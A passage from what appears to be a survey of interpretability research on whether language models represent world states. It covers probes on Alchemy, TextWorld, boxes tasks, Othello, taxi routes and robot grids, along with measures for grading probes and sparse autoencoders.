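$$s_k = e^\top W_k\, z + b_k, \qquad k \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}, \text{unknown}\},$$

and picks the highest. For Alchemy it compares all the contents a beaker could have, marks the best match as true and marks the rest as false.

The probe takes the proposition as an input, so one set of weights works for every proposition in the dataset. This partly overcomes the limit Chalmers noted, that each new proposition needs a new probe. But the probe's success still depends on how the researcher expresses the fact, as with "mine" and "black" in Othello. When Li, Nye and Andreas replaced the sentence "the second beaker has three red" with a list of numbers recording the beaker's position and the amount of each colour, the share of beakers the probe got right for BART fell from 75.0 to 45.7 percent.

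### Whole states and single entities

The probe's entity score is the percentage of entities (or, in TextWorld, also of pairs of entities) for which it gets every proposition right. Its whole-state score is the percentage of texts for which it gets every proposition right.

| | Alchemy, whole state | Alchemy, entity | TextWorld, whole state | TextWorld, entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
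| BART | 7.6 | 75.0 | 48.7 | 95.2 |
| Random weights | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
| Always guess the initial state | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
| Always guess the most common final state | 0.0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

T5's score on Alchemy is high when measured by entity, but only 10.6 points above that of a network with random weights. Its score by whole state is low, but far above every baseline.

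Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate across entities. If a probe gets each of seven beakers right 75.5 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right 14 percent of the time ($0.755^7$), which is close to T5's score. TextWorld has more entities and pairs of entities, so even a 3 percent error rate on each makes nearly half of the states wrong.

The errors are not really independent, though. Guessing that nothing has changed is right for 62.7 percent of beakers, because most instructions leave most beakers alone, but it never gets a whole state right, because every text changes something. Li, Nye and Andreas report that BART's error rate was 13.3 percent for beakers whose contents stayed the same and 44.6 percent for those whose contents changed. So about 54 points of BART's entity score of 75.0 come from unchanged beakers and 21 from changed ones.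 On the unchanged beakers, a probe could have succeeded by copying the opening description, which is in the phrase it reads. The probe recovered the new contents of a changed beaker about 55 percent of the time, which is more informative because guessing the initial state would always fail there.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) report in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* that a reanalysis by Kim and Schuster (2023) also traced most of the published accuracy to trivial cases. This is a fair criticism of the entity score, but it applies less to the whole-state score, which gives a probe credit only if it gets the difficult beakers right as well as the easy ones.

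T5 reached entity scores of 74.1 in Alchemy and 94.3 in TextWorld without any training on the mini-worlds, while networks trained only on the mini-worlds reached 62.8 and 81.2, no better than the best baselines. The models therefore learned most of the information the probe reads from ordinary text. The linear probe may also miss much of the information in the encoder's activations. When Li, Nye and Andreas trained a full BART decoder to write out the final contents of the beakers from those activations, it got 53.5 percent of whole states right, compared with 7.6 percent for the linear probe. The same decoder on a random encoder got none right. However, a decoder can do much of the computation itself, so this doesn't establish that the encoder had already computed the final state.

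### Where in the text the state is readable

Li, Nye and Andreas also varied the localizer, which selects the tokens the probe reads. In Alchemy, the probe predicted a beaker's final contents best from the colour word in that beaker's opening description. When it read another beaker's description instead, it did barely better than guessing the most common final state.

TextWorld gave a different result. Li, Nye and Andreas paired each entity at random with another and read the first one's state from mentions of the second, for example whether the chest is open from mentions of the old key. This lowered T5's score by 1.4 points on entities (from 94.6 to 93.2) and 3.4 points on whole states. BART's entity score fell by 2.4 points and its whole-state score did not change. They conclude that an entity's state is roughly local to its mentions, to a degree that depends on the data, but this overstates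 how local it is in TextWorld. They compare the exercise to a control task, and by that standard the probe's selectivity is low. Perhaps the encoder copies the state of the room to every noun. The probe may also rely on how often each proposition is true, since the proposition is one of its inputs and guessing the most common state already gives 81.8.

### Emptying a beaker by transplant

To test whether the models use the information the probe reads, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote pairs of texts with the same opening description. The first text continues with an instruction to drain the first beaker, and the second with an instruction to drain the second beaker. They ran both texts through the encoder, then replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker's opening description with the corresponding activations from the second text. No real input produced this mixture, but if the activations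 encode contents, they should now represent both beakers as empty. The decoder generated the next instruction from the mixture, and a program checked whether that instruction involved draining, pouring or mixing from an empty beaker.

With the mixture, 75.4 percent of T5's instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 37.9 percent for the unedited first text and 29.1 percent for the second. For BART the figures were 57.7, 20.4 and 16.1 percent.

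Unlike the Othello edits, this one does not use the probe. It moves a whole block of activations from one text to another, with everything they contain. The decoder evidently uses something in that block, which could be the beaker's contents or a simpler mark that an instruction has drained this beaker. The test has no cases in which the two would lead to different instructions. Li, Nye and Andreas say the experiment relates the state to the model's behaviour only in a very general way.

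Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, later tested the same model, BART, and got worse results. The test used 100 Alchemy texts, each with a list of possible next instructions, some of which could not be carried out. BART ranked a valid instruction first 48 percent of the time, which is within the range for random choice (45.6 ± 4.7 percent). Toshniwal concludes that even if BART has learned the state, it most likely does not use it to predict the next sentence.

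The two findings conflict less than they seem to. With only 100 texts, the score of 48 has a standard error of 5 points, so the test could have missed a modest advantage over chance. The transplant was also done under easier conditions, using template-written texts and a beaker that a single instruction had emptied. On template-written Alchemy texts, the linear probe recovered 35.9 percent of whole states from BART rather than 7.6 percent. A model may well use the state when it represents that state accurately, and do little better than guessing otherwise. BART's size was not the obstacle, since when Toshniwal also trained it to write out the world state, using the same labels, it got 57.8 percent of whole states right and chose a valid next instruction 70 percent of the time.

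### Seven boxes and a hundred objects

More recent work uses the boxes task, a mini-world designed by Kim and Schuster. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and describes up to twelve operations, and the model must then say what one box contains. If no operation affected that box, the model can simply copy the opening description. To separate these trivial cases, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports its results by how many operations affected the box.

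Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied the internals of larger models on this task, mainly CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. In one of their texts, Box 0 starts with an apple and Box 1 with a peach. The text then adds a watch to Box 1, moves the apple there too, and ends with "Box 1 contains the". A model that tracks the contents correctly should continue with the peach, the watch and the apple.

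They took the activation at the last word, "the", and trained two sets of linear probes on it, each with one probe per object for the dataset's 100 objects. A *global* probe predicted which box held the object, if any. A *local* probe predicted only whether the object was in the box being asked about. Both sets should work if the model updates a record of every box's contents as it processes the text, but only the local probes should work if it gathers the relevant information once it reaches the question.

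For CodeLlama, the global probes stayed below 30 percent accuracy, where chance is about 12, and the local probes came close to 90, where chance is given as 50. Both figures count only objects that the text mentions. Other probes detected very accurately whether the text had mentioned an object. Llama showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve the relevant facts in parallel at the end instead of building up the world state as they go.

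The gap between 30 and 90 percent exaggerates the contrast, because 90 percent is easier to reach than it seems. An object can be in only one of seven boxes, so if the questions cover all boxes equally, a probe that always answered "not in this box" would be right about 86 percent of the time. It is more informative that the local probes found 63 percent of the objects that were in the box, and were right in 57 percent of the cases where they reported one. The probes therefore do recover information about the queried box, but with many errors.

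The global figure, however, closely fits their conclusion. If an activation held the queried box's number and contents and nothing about the other six, a probe could use it to place one object in seven correctly, and lucky guesses about the rest would bring the total to about 27 percent. A score below 30 percent therefore leaves very little room for information about the other boxes.

The state might also be stored earlier in the text, at the phrases that describe the operations. Tang and colleagues trained probes at the box number in each phrase to predict what that box contained at that point in the text. Accuracy was again high, at 88 percent for CodeLlama and 85 percent for Llama. But the probes identified only 29 percent of the objects present for CodeLlama and 51 percent for Llama, and only 13 and 15 percent of the objects they predicted were actually in the box.

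### A removal that applies to every box

The boxes study also found a fault in the models that correct labels had concealed. When a text removes the jar from Box 2, the models attach a mark to the word "jar" that makes them less likely to name a jar later, whichever box the question is about. The original dataset never has two objects of the same kind, so removing the jar from Box 2 gives the same labels and correct answers as removing it from the world.

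Tang and colleagues wrote new texts in which the two differ. In some, the pill is in two boxes and the text removes it from one. CodeLlama then wrongly left it out of the other box in 56 percent of cases, and Llama in 27 percent. In others, the hat is in Box 3 and the text removes it from Box 0, which has no hat. Asked about Box 3, CodeLlama left the hat out in 84 percent of cases and Llama in 49 percent. When a text removed an object and then put it into another box, CodeLlama failed in 62 percent of cases and Llama in 1 percent. Erasing the mark from one layer's activations restored the object to the answer in roughly two thirds of the failures of the first two kinds, and less often in the third.

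The labels for the text with the hat depend on the convention that an impossible instruction does nothing. A human reader might suppose instead that the writer meant Box 3. The labeling program has to use one reading, and a model that follows the other is counted as wrong.

### Why the two studies disagree

Li, Nye and Andreas found states that a linear probe could read, and Tang and colleagues found that larger and newer models do not hold the full state. Much of the difference comes from how the networks process text. The encoders of BART and T5 take in the whole input at once, so the activation at a beaker's first mention can reflect an instruction that comes ten words later. CodeLlama and Llama read from left to right, so their activation at the first mention of Box 1 cannot reflect a watch that is put in afterward. They can only store the new contents at a later position in the text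 or work them out when the question arrives.

The two studies also define the full state differently. In Alchemy, Li, Nye and Andreas assembled it from seven readings at seven places in the text, one for each beaker, and could read almost nothing about one beaker from another's description. In the boxes study, the global probes had to recover the state of every box from a single activation. The Alchemy result is compatible with the boxes result. The TextWorld result is harder to reconcile with it, because the state of one object could be read from mentions of another, but TextWorld's labels were also partly machine-made and its baselines were high.

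Training may matter too. BART and T5 had learned to predict the next instruction, which might concern any beaker, so tracking the contents of all of them would help. The boxes texts always end with a question about one box, and Tang and colleagues did not train their models on the task. They suggest that models tend to compute only the facts relevant to their goal and may not track the rest before the question is asked.

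With the bare prompt used for probing, the models often failed the task itself. CodeLlama listed a non-empty box's exact contents in at most 29 percent of cases, and Llama was right in at most 56 percent of cases in a separate test that included empty boxes. The probes were therefore used to look for a full state in models that often could not give even the part they were asked for. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama got 91 percent right when one operation affected the box, so probing it with that prompt would be a fairer test.

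Drożdż and Heilbron suspect that the boxes task is the problem, since it resembles running a program more than reading. They used templates to generate short stories in which characters carry objects between places, and compared the probabilities that models gave to the right and wrong locations. Pythia, a family of openly released models, matched human readers at 410 million parameters, and models of about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes. This shows that fairly small models can answer such questions. It does not show when they work out the answer, because the study measured outputs and not activations.

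The human readers in that study had 40 seconds for each story and 15 to respond. They were right 75 percent of the time when they wrote the location themselves and 79 percent when they chose between options. Labels from such quick readers would have been wrong for about one story in four or five, though careful annotators with the text in front of them would surely do better. The program's labels were all correct because Drożdż and Heilbron restricted the plots. They let characters pick things up, carry them and put them down, since these actions leave no doubt about where an object is, and left out events that turn one thing into another.

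## What can be checked when the world is fully known?

When a program can compute every label, researchers can also work out how to interpret a probe's score. Suppose a probe scores 0.6, where 1 is perfect. If a few simple facts about the input are enough to score 0.58, the probe has found almost nothing that the network worked out for itself. If those facts are only enough to score 0.1, and the whole input is too ambiguous for anyone to score above 0.65, the network has worked out nearly everything it could.

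### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Pranjal Garg turns this comparison into a measure in *How High Is 0.6?*, a single-author preprint. The researcher starts with a target $T$, the fact to probe for, and the full input $I$ that the network receives. The researcher then declares a restricted input $O$, a set of simple features of $I$. The *floor* is the best score that anyone could get from $O$ alone, the *ceiling* is the best score from all of $I$, and the *headroom* is the gap between them. For a numerical target the score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variation that a prediction accounts for, so always guessing the average scores 0. The definitions are

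$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

When the target is a category, such as the state of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead of $R^2$. $U$ is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers. No probe can beat the ceiling on average, because the network computes its activations from $I$. But a probe can score below the floor, in which case its score is not evidence that the activations hold anything beyond the simple features.

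A network with random weights also gives a baseline, but it is hard to tell which facts a probe can easily read from its activations. With a floor, the researcher states those facts in advance.

### The Othello scores again

In Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg computed three floors. The first uses only the move number and the square's position. The second adds whether anyone played on the square in the last four moves, which player did, and how far the square is from the latest move. The third adds whether anyone has ever played there, which player did, and how long ago. This information describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped, so the gap between the third floor and the ceiling is due to flipping.

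The table gives the percentage of headroom each probe recovered. The floors shown are for colour labels, and the floors for relative labels ("mine" and "theirs") are almost the same.

| Information behind the floor | Floor | Nonlinear probe, colour (0.89) | Linear probe, colour (0.74) | Linear probe, relative (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 72 | 33 | 96 |
| Recent moves as well | 0.66 | 68 | 24 | 96 |
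| Every disc placed as well | 0.80 | 45 | −30 | 92 |

For the nonlinear probe in the last row, for example, $U = (0.89 - 0.80)/(1 - 0.80) = 0.45$.

The third floor is high mainly because a record of past moves shows which squares are empty, and 46 percent of the squares in Garg's sample are empty. The floor is right on only 64 percent of occupied squares, and $0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.64$ gives 0.81, close to its overall score. The linear colour probe falls below this floor because it distinguishes little more than occupied squares from empty ones.

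The nonlinear probe's 45 percent probably reflects a shortage of training examples more than the network itself. Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used, and describes the results as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe was 98.3 percent accurate, and putting that figure into the formula raises the recovered share to about 91 percent. But their linear colour probes did not exceed the third floor either, even with more training data.

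The floor also depends on the choice of classifier and features. Garg estimated it by training several kinds of classifier on the declared features and keeping the best. A stronger classifier could raise it, and so could adding a feature that roughly estimates which discs had flipped. No program can compute the ceiling for real text, so Garg sets it to 1 there, which can only lower a positive $U$.

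### When the score falls but the network has not forgotten

The ceiling matters most when it changes, as Garg shows with an artificial task based on meta-analysis, the statistical method for combining several studies of the same effect. Study $i$ reports an estimate $x_i$ and a sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, which measures the noise expected from its limited sample. The true effects also differ from study to study, with an unreported variance $\tau^2$. The best way to combine the studies is to weight each estimate $x_i$ by $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$.

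Garg trained small transformers to estimate the overall effect from the $x_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$. A network that does this well has to infer $\tau^2$ from how widely the estimates scatter. The probes looked for the logarithm of the total weight,

$$T = \log \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2},$$

and the floor used the sampling variances alone. Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise, rather than real differences between studies, caused most of the scatter.

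| | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Changed data | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

Noisier estimates contain less information about $\tau^2$, so even an ideal statistician would score only 0.47 on the changed data. Without this ceiling, the network would appear to have lost much of its information about the weights, judging either by its raw score or by its score minus the floor, which falls from 0.63 to 0.31.

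Headroom can also shrink because the floor rises, which happens when the target stops depending on the hidden quantity and the simple features become enough to predict it. This is easy to confuse with a falling ceiling, and Garg expected some of both here. The ceiling fell by 0.35, and the floor rose by only 0.08. Garg could compute these figures exactly, by numerical integration, because the equations that generated the data were known.

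Garg concludes that the data lost information but the representation did not. This fits what a probe can read, but the network's own answers got worse. Its error was within 3 percent of the lowest possible on the original data, and 2.1 to 2.6 times the lowest possible on the changed data. The network apparently kept the information in a readable form but used it less well.

### A robot whose commands could have meant something else

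A floor does not show how much a powerful probe computes by itself. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) measures this by comparing the original world with one that has different rules.

Their world is an eight-by-eight grid with a robot that obeys five commands: move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Each training text gives the starting grid, the final grid and a program of six to ten commands that turns the first into the second. A transformer with 350 million parameters, trained on a million such texts, wrote correct programs for 92.4 percent of new pairs of grids. The texts never show the grids in between, but a simulator can compute them. After every command, it can therefore label the robot's position, its direction and whether it is facing a rock.

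Jin and Rinard describe this process with a structural causal model, a diagram showing which variables determine which others. The starting grid and the commands are random, and each later grid depends on the previous grid and the next command. Because the model is complete, they can work out what the labels would have been if the commands had meant something else. In their main comparison, "turn right" makes the robot turn left, "turn left" makes it move, and "move" makes it turn right. They relabel the same programs under these rules and train a second probe on the same activations. The two probes should do about equally well if they work out the labels themselves, but the probe trained on the real labels should do better if the network has learned the real rules.

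Write $A(X,Y)$ for a probe's accuracy when the network has trained on texts from world $X$ and the labels follow the rules of world $Y$. Let $M$ be the real world and $M'$ the altered one. The network's contribution is

$$A(M,M) - A(M',M),$$

the drop in accuracy if the network had grown up in the other world while the probe's task stayed the same. Measuring it directly would require training a second network. Jin and Rinard instead measure $A(M,M) - A(M,M')$, which requires only a second probe. They show that this is a safe substitute under two conditions:

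$$A(M',M') \ge A(M,M) \qquad\text{and}\qquad A(M,M') \ge A(M',M).$$

The second condition ensures that the substitute subtracts a number at least as large as the correct one, so the substitute may understate the network's contribution but cannot overstate it. The first condition guarantees the same when the two worlds are swapped.

Jin and Rinard argue that the conditions hold because the altered world is the real one with its commands renamed. This argument is correct when two commands swap meanings. For a rotation of three commands, renaming does not guarantee the second condition, because rotating the meanings one way is different from rotating them the other way. This seems not to matter in practice, since swapping only "move" and "turn left" gave nearly the same results.

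The table shows accuracies in percent, and the brackets show the part that Jin and Rinard can attribute to the network. Grids after 6 to 10 commands are listed separately from grids after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 commands because only the first group appeared in training as final grids.

| Probe | After 6–10 commands | After 1–5 or 11–15 commands |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 48 (12) | 52 (4) |
| Two hidden layers | 51 (15) | 58 (7) |

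The raw scores are higher for the grids that never appeared in training, but the network's measured contribution is lower. The raw scores may be high partly because half of these grids occur within five commands of the start, when the robot cannot have gone far. The difference between real and altered labels was also positive for linear probes, and for probes trained on one group of grids and tested on the other. This is good evidence that the network represents states it was never shown.

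The bracketed numbers are small partly because the comparison is strict. A probe with two hidden layers scored about 36 percent on grids after 6 to 10 commands under rules that were not in the network's training data. Some of that accuracy comes from the probe's computation and some from facts that are the same in both worlds, such as where the robot starts, and the network may represent those facts too.

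Swapping left and right gave differences around zero. Jin and Rinard attribute this to the similarity of the two sets of labels. The swap usually just mirrors the robot's path, so a probe that can read the true path could produce the mirrored one with little extra computation. In their view, one positive result from a valid comparison is enough to show that the network learned the hidden states, but a null result doesn't show that it failed to learn them.

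An earlier version of the experiment, from 2023, had two flaws that could have distorted this comparison. It probed programs that the network had written itself, with the true final grid visible in the input, so the input leaked information about the real rules. One of its altered worlds also made the marker commands turn the robot. This made the robot's path harder to follow, which alone could have lowered the probe's score. The 2024 version uses random programs and replaces the final grid in the input with a copy of the starting grid.

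Hewitt and Liang's control tasks also compare real labels with substitutes, but their substitutes are arbitrary tags that a probe can only memorise, whereas the robot's altered labels come from a world as orderly as the real one. Building such altered labels requires knowing what the texts would have been under other rules, which is rarely possible for real language. Jin and Rinard ask what the data would look like in a world where "dog" is an adverb, and see no good answer.

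### Grading autoencoders against the board

Some methods look for a network's features without any labels, and a known world can grade these too. The most common is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few features out of many:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b.$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i(x) \ge 0$, which is zero for most features on any one input. In the standard version, training minimises

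$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where the first term penalises a bad copy and the second penalises active features. Nothing in this formula refers to what the features should mean. Researchers hope that each one will match something a person can name, but for ordinary text nobody has a list of the features that an autoencoder ought to find. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, such as how well the network still predicts when the copy $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$.

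For a board game, researchers have at least part of the list. An early test on an Othello network, which Cao and colleagues cite, found autoencoder features for only 9 of 180 board facts that linear probes could read. Later changes to the autoencoder's design and the choice of layer raised the count to 33. The test looked for single features that could classify a square, which may be the wrong way to judge an autoencoder.

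In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two measures that separate these possibilities. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on the Othello network and as many on a chess network. They listed 128 board properties for Othello and 768 for chess, one for each kind of piece on each square.

Both measures use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision is how often the property holds when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the property holds. *Coverage* finds the feature with the highest F1 score for each property and averages those scores. *Board reconstruction* combines features. It first selects every feature that indicates some property with at least 95 percent precision on 1,000 games. It then rebuilds the boards of 1,000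 other games from the selected features that are active, and computes the F1 score of the result.

| | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The best autoencoders thus recover most of the Othello board, though few of their features correspond to single squares. For example, a feature might be active only when D5 and D6 both hold the current player's discs. Used to detect the player's disc on D5, it gives no false positives, but it misses every position in which D6 holds something else. If it detects 35 percent of the positions with that disc on D5, its F1 score is 0.52. Several such features, each tied to a different neighbour, could together identify D5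 every time.

The coverage figures for Othello may also be too low. Cao and colleagues report that the evaluation suite averages over 192 properties although only 128 of them can receive a nonzero score, so no autoencoder can exceed 0.667. Correcting for this would raise the autoencoder score of 0.52 to 0.78. The linear probe's 0.99 is above that limit and so cannot have come from the same calculation, which makes the comparison between the two rows uncertain.

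Autoencoders with 8,192 features did no better than those with 4,096 on the older, indirect measures, but they did better on both of the new measures based on the board. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on properties chosen by researchers, so an autoencoder gets no credit for a useful feature that is missing from the list. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares autoencoders with linear probes on Othello and favours autoencoders for features that combine several facts, because linear probes mainly find whatever helps them classify. The Othello scores from the new measures do not settle this, since each of the 128 properties concerns a single square.

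Researchers can have a complete list of the true features only if they invent the activations as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from a few of them. It then trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. Three of them accounted for 67 to 73 percent of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the true directions. The fourth recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Real activations may have a structure that is easier to recover than random directions, but the artificial ones did satisfy the method's assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions.

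*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides more realistic artificial data, with features that are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains autoencoders on artificial activations from a version with 16,384 known directions. It then tests whether the benchmark scores researchers use for real language models rise when an autoencoder recovers more of the true features.

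### Grading a detector of illegal moves

Cao and colleagues used the rules of Othello in the same way to grade their detector of illegal moves. If $z_t$ is the activation at move $t$, the detector first measures the length of each step,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert,$$

and compares it with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of steps at the same point in legal games. The result, $g_t = -(d_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$, is high when the step is unusually short. The suspicion score for a move is then

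$$S_t = \sqrt{2}\,\left(\frac{g_t + g_{t+1} + g_{t+2} + g_{t+3}}{4} - \frac{g_{t-4} + g_{t-3} + g_{t-2} + g_{t-1}}{4}\right),$$

which compares the four steps starting at the move with the four before it.

For the test, Cao and colleagues replaced one move in each of 500 games with an illegal one. The later moves, left unchanged, may then make no sense on the new board, which could itself disturb the activations. To control for this, the researchers also made games with a different legal move at the same point, where the later moves no longer fit either.

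Their overall result, about 0.68, is an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, with ties counting half. Suppose two illegal moves score 3 and 1, and two legal moves score 2 and 0. The illegal move scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Calculating an AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold above which a move counts as illegal.

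The AUROC was higher, about 0.76, for moves to empty squares that flank nothing. It was only about 0.60 for moves to occupied squares, although those are the simplest violations to describe. Cao and colleagues then measured the steps between autoencoder features instead of between activations. The best of eight autoencoders raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75, which is probably a little too high because they chose it by its score on the same 500 games. A linear probe trained on labelled moves reached 0.94.

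The detector does not train on illegal moves, but it still relies on some labels. It learns what a normal step looks like from games known to be legal, and Cao and colleagues used labelled moves to choose a threshold for practical use. At that threshold it flagged 66 percent of illegal moves and 32 percent of legal ones. When the network played 1,000 games by sampling its own moves, 885 contained no illegal move. If the same rates held in those games, the detector would raise about 16 false alarms per game and catch a game's first illegal move about once in 13 games. AUROC does not depend on how rare illegal moves are, so it does not reflect how far false alarms would outnumber correct detections.

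## What do perfect labels leave unsettled?

Researchers still disagree about whether Othello-GPT has a "world model", even though a program supplies every label, a linear probe recovers nearly the whole board, and editing the network's representation of the board changes the predicted moves. They disagree partly because they mean different things by the term. Chawla and colleagues define it as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. Othello-GPT meets that definition. Taken literally, though, the definition also covers the bare list of moves, because anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from it. Requiring a linear probe to recover the board excludes the move list by limiting how much computation the reconstruction may involve. Critics also ask whether the network makes the same predictions whenever the board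 is the same, and whether it uses the board when it learns a new task.

### Two histories that lead to the same place

Legal moves are weak evidence that a network tracks a board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of states.

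Their alternative uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with finitely many states. Two histories that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations. For any two different states, some continuation is legal from one and not from the other, but it may be many moves long, so a test of single moves can miss it. Let $q(s)$ be the state after history $s$, and $L(q)$ the set of continuations that are legal from $q$. Let $L^m(s)$ be the set that model $m$ accepts after $s$, which in practice means that every step gets a probability above 1 percent. The model has recovered the world if

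$$L^m(s) = L(q(s)) \quad \text{for every history } s.$$

To test *compression*, Vafa and colleagues take two histories that lead to the same state, draw 30 continuations from the model after one of them, and check whether the model also accepts these after the other. A single rejection counts as failure. To test *distinction*, they take two different states and look for the shortest continuations that are legal from the first but not the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts only from the first state. Precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts only from the first state that are in fact legal only from that state.

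They applied the tests to the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, and to three networks they had trained themselves on taxi routes.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
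| Taxi, shortest routes with varied distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The network trained on random games passes Vafa and colleagues' tests, and they say that it recovers the true world model. Most of the probing evidence from Othello concerns this network, so the result helps defend that evidence. The network trained on championship games fails. Vafa and colleagues write that older measures show the two networks performing similarly, but this somewhat understates the difference that probes found. Even at the best layer, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe made more than five times as many errors on the championship network as on the random-game network.

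The compression score of zero may also be too harsh. Every legal move in a random game usually has a probability well above 1 percent, but a bad legal move in a championship game can have a probability below that. Players who reach the same board through different openings may then play differently. A network that represents the board perfectly could therefore fail the test because it also predicts playing style.

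A second experiment avoids this problem. Vafa and colleagues let each network play whole games, but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. When they replaced 1 percent of moves, the share of games without an illegal move fell from 100 to 66 percent for the championship network. About 45 percent of 60-move games would contain at least one replacement at that rate, so roughly three quarters of the games with a replacement included an illegal move. The random-game network stayed at 97 percent or above even when they replaced half of the moves. The championship network evidently does not track the board reliably once play leaves the positions that strong players reach.

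### A ride with a known location and a faulty map

Each training sequence for the taxi networks gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions through Manhattan, which the study represents as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The map provides a perfect label for the ride's position after every turn. Nearly 100 percent of the networks' predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection 91 to 99 percent of the time.

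The network trained on random walks has the highest probe score, 99 percent, yet it fails the compression test for half of the states. It passes every time when Vafa and colleagues check only the next turn, so the failures come from longer continuations. A few errors are enough to cause them. Thirty continuations of 50 turns contain 1,500 predictions in total, and if the network erred independently on one prediction in 2,000, it would fail about half of the time.

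Vafa and colleagues have evidence that the errors are more than occasional slips. They reconstructed a map from 6,400 routes generated by this network, using an algorithm that invented a street only when real ones could not account for a route. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to Manhattan.

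This map was still good enough for driving. When Vafa and colleagues replaced half of the random-walk network's turns with random legal ones, it completed a valid route 97 percent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes was far more fragile. Its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 percent when they replaced one turn in a hundred with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, and to 6 percent when they replaced one in ten.

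The probe had labels for the ride's location and correctly showed that the network represented it, but it had no labels for which streets leave each intersection. A network can represent its position accurately while storing a faulty map. Board edits in Othello test more than a position probe does, because they show what the network predicts from a changed state, but they usually test only one move ahead.

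Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in language models given clues about how three people are seated. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the clues, much like the information states used for text worlds. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but it treated two equivalent sets of clues alike only 21 percent of the time. The best of the eight models did so 53 percent of the time.

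### Learning a new task from a hundred examples

A network might use the board to choose moves and still make no use of it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test for this with what they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow both. Despite its name, the method does not train a classifier on frozen activations. For Othello it works as follows:

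1. Compute the board after each of many short lists of moves.
2. Toss a coin for each board, and give every list that leads to that board the resulting label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled lists, so that all its weights can change.
4. Record the copy's predictions for lists outside those 100.
5. Repeat with new coin tosses until there are 100 copies, and compare their predictions for pairs of lists.

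If $\phi(x)$ is the board after list $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction of the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$, the two scores are

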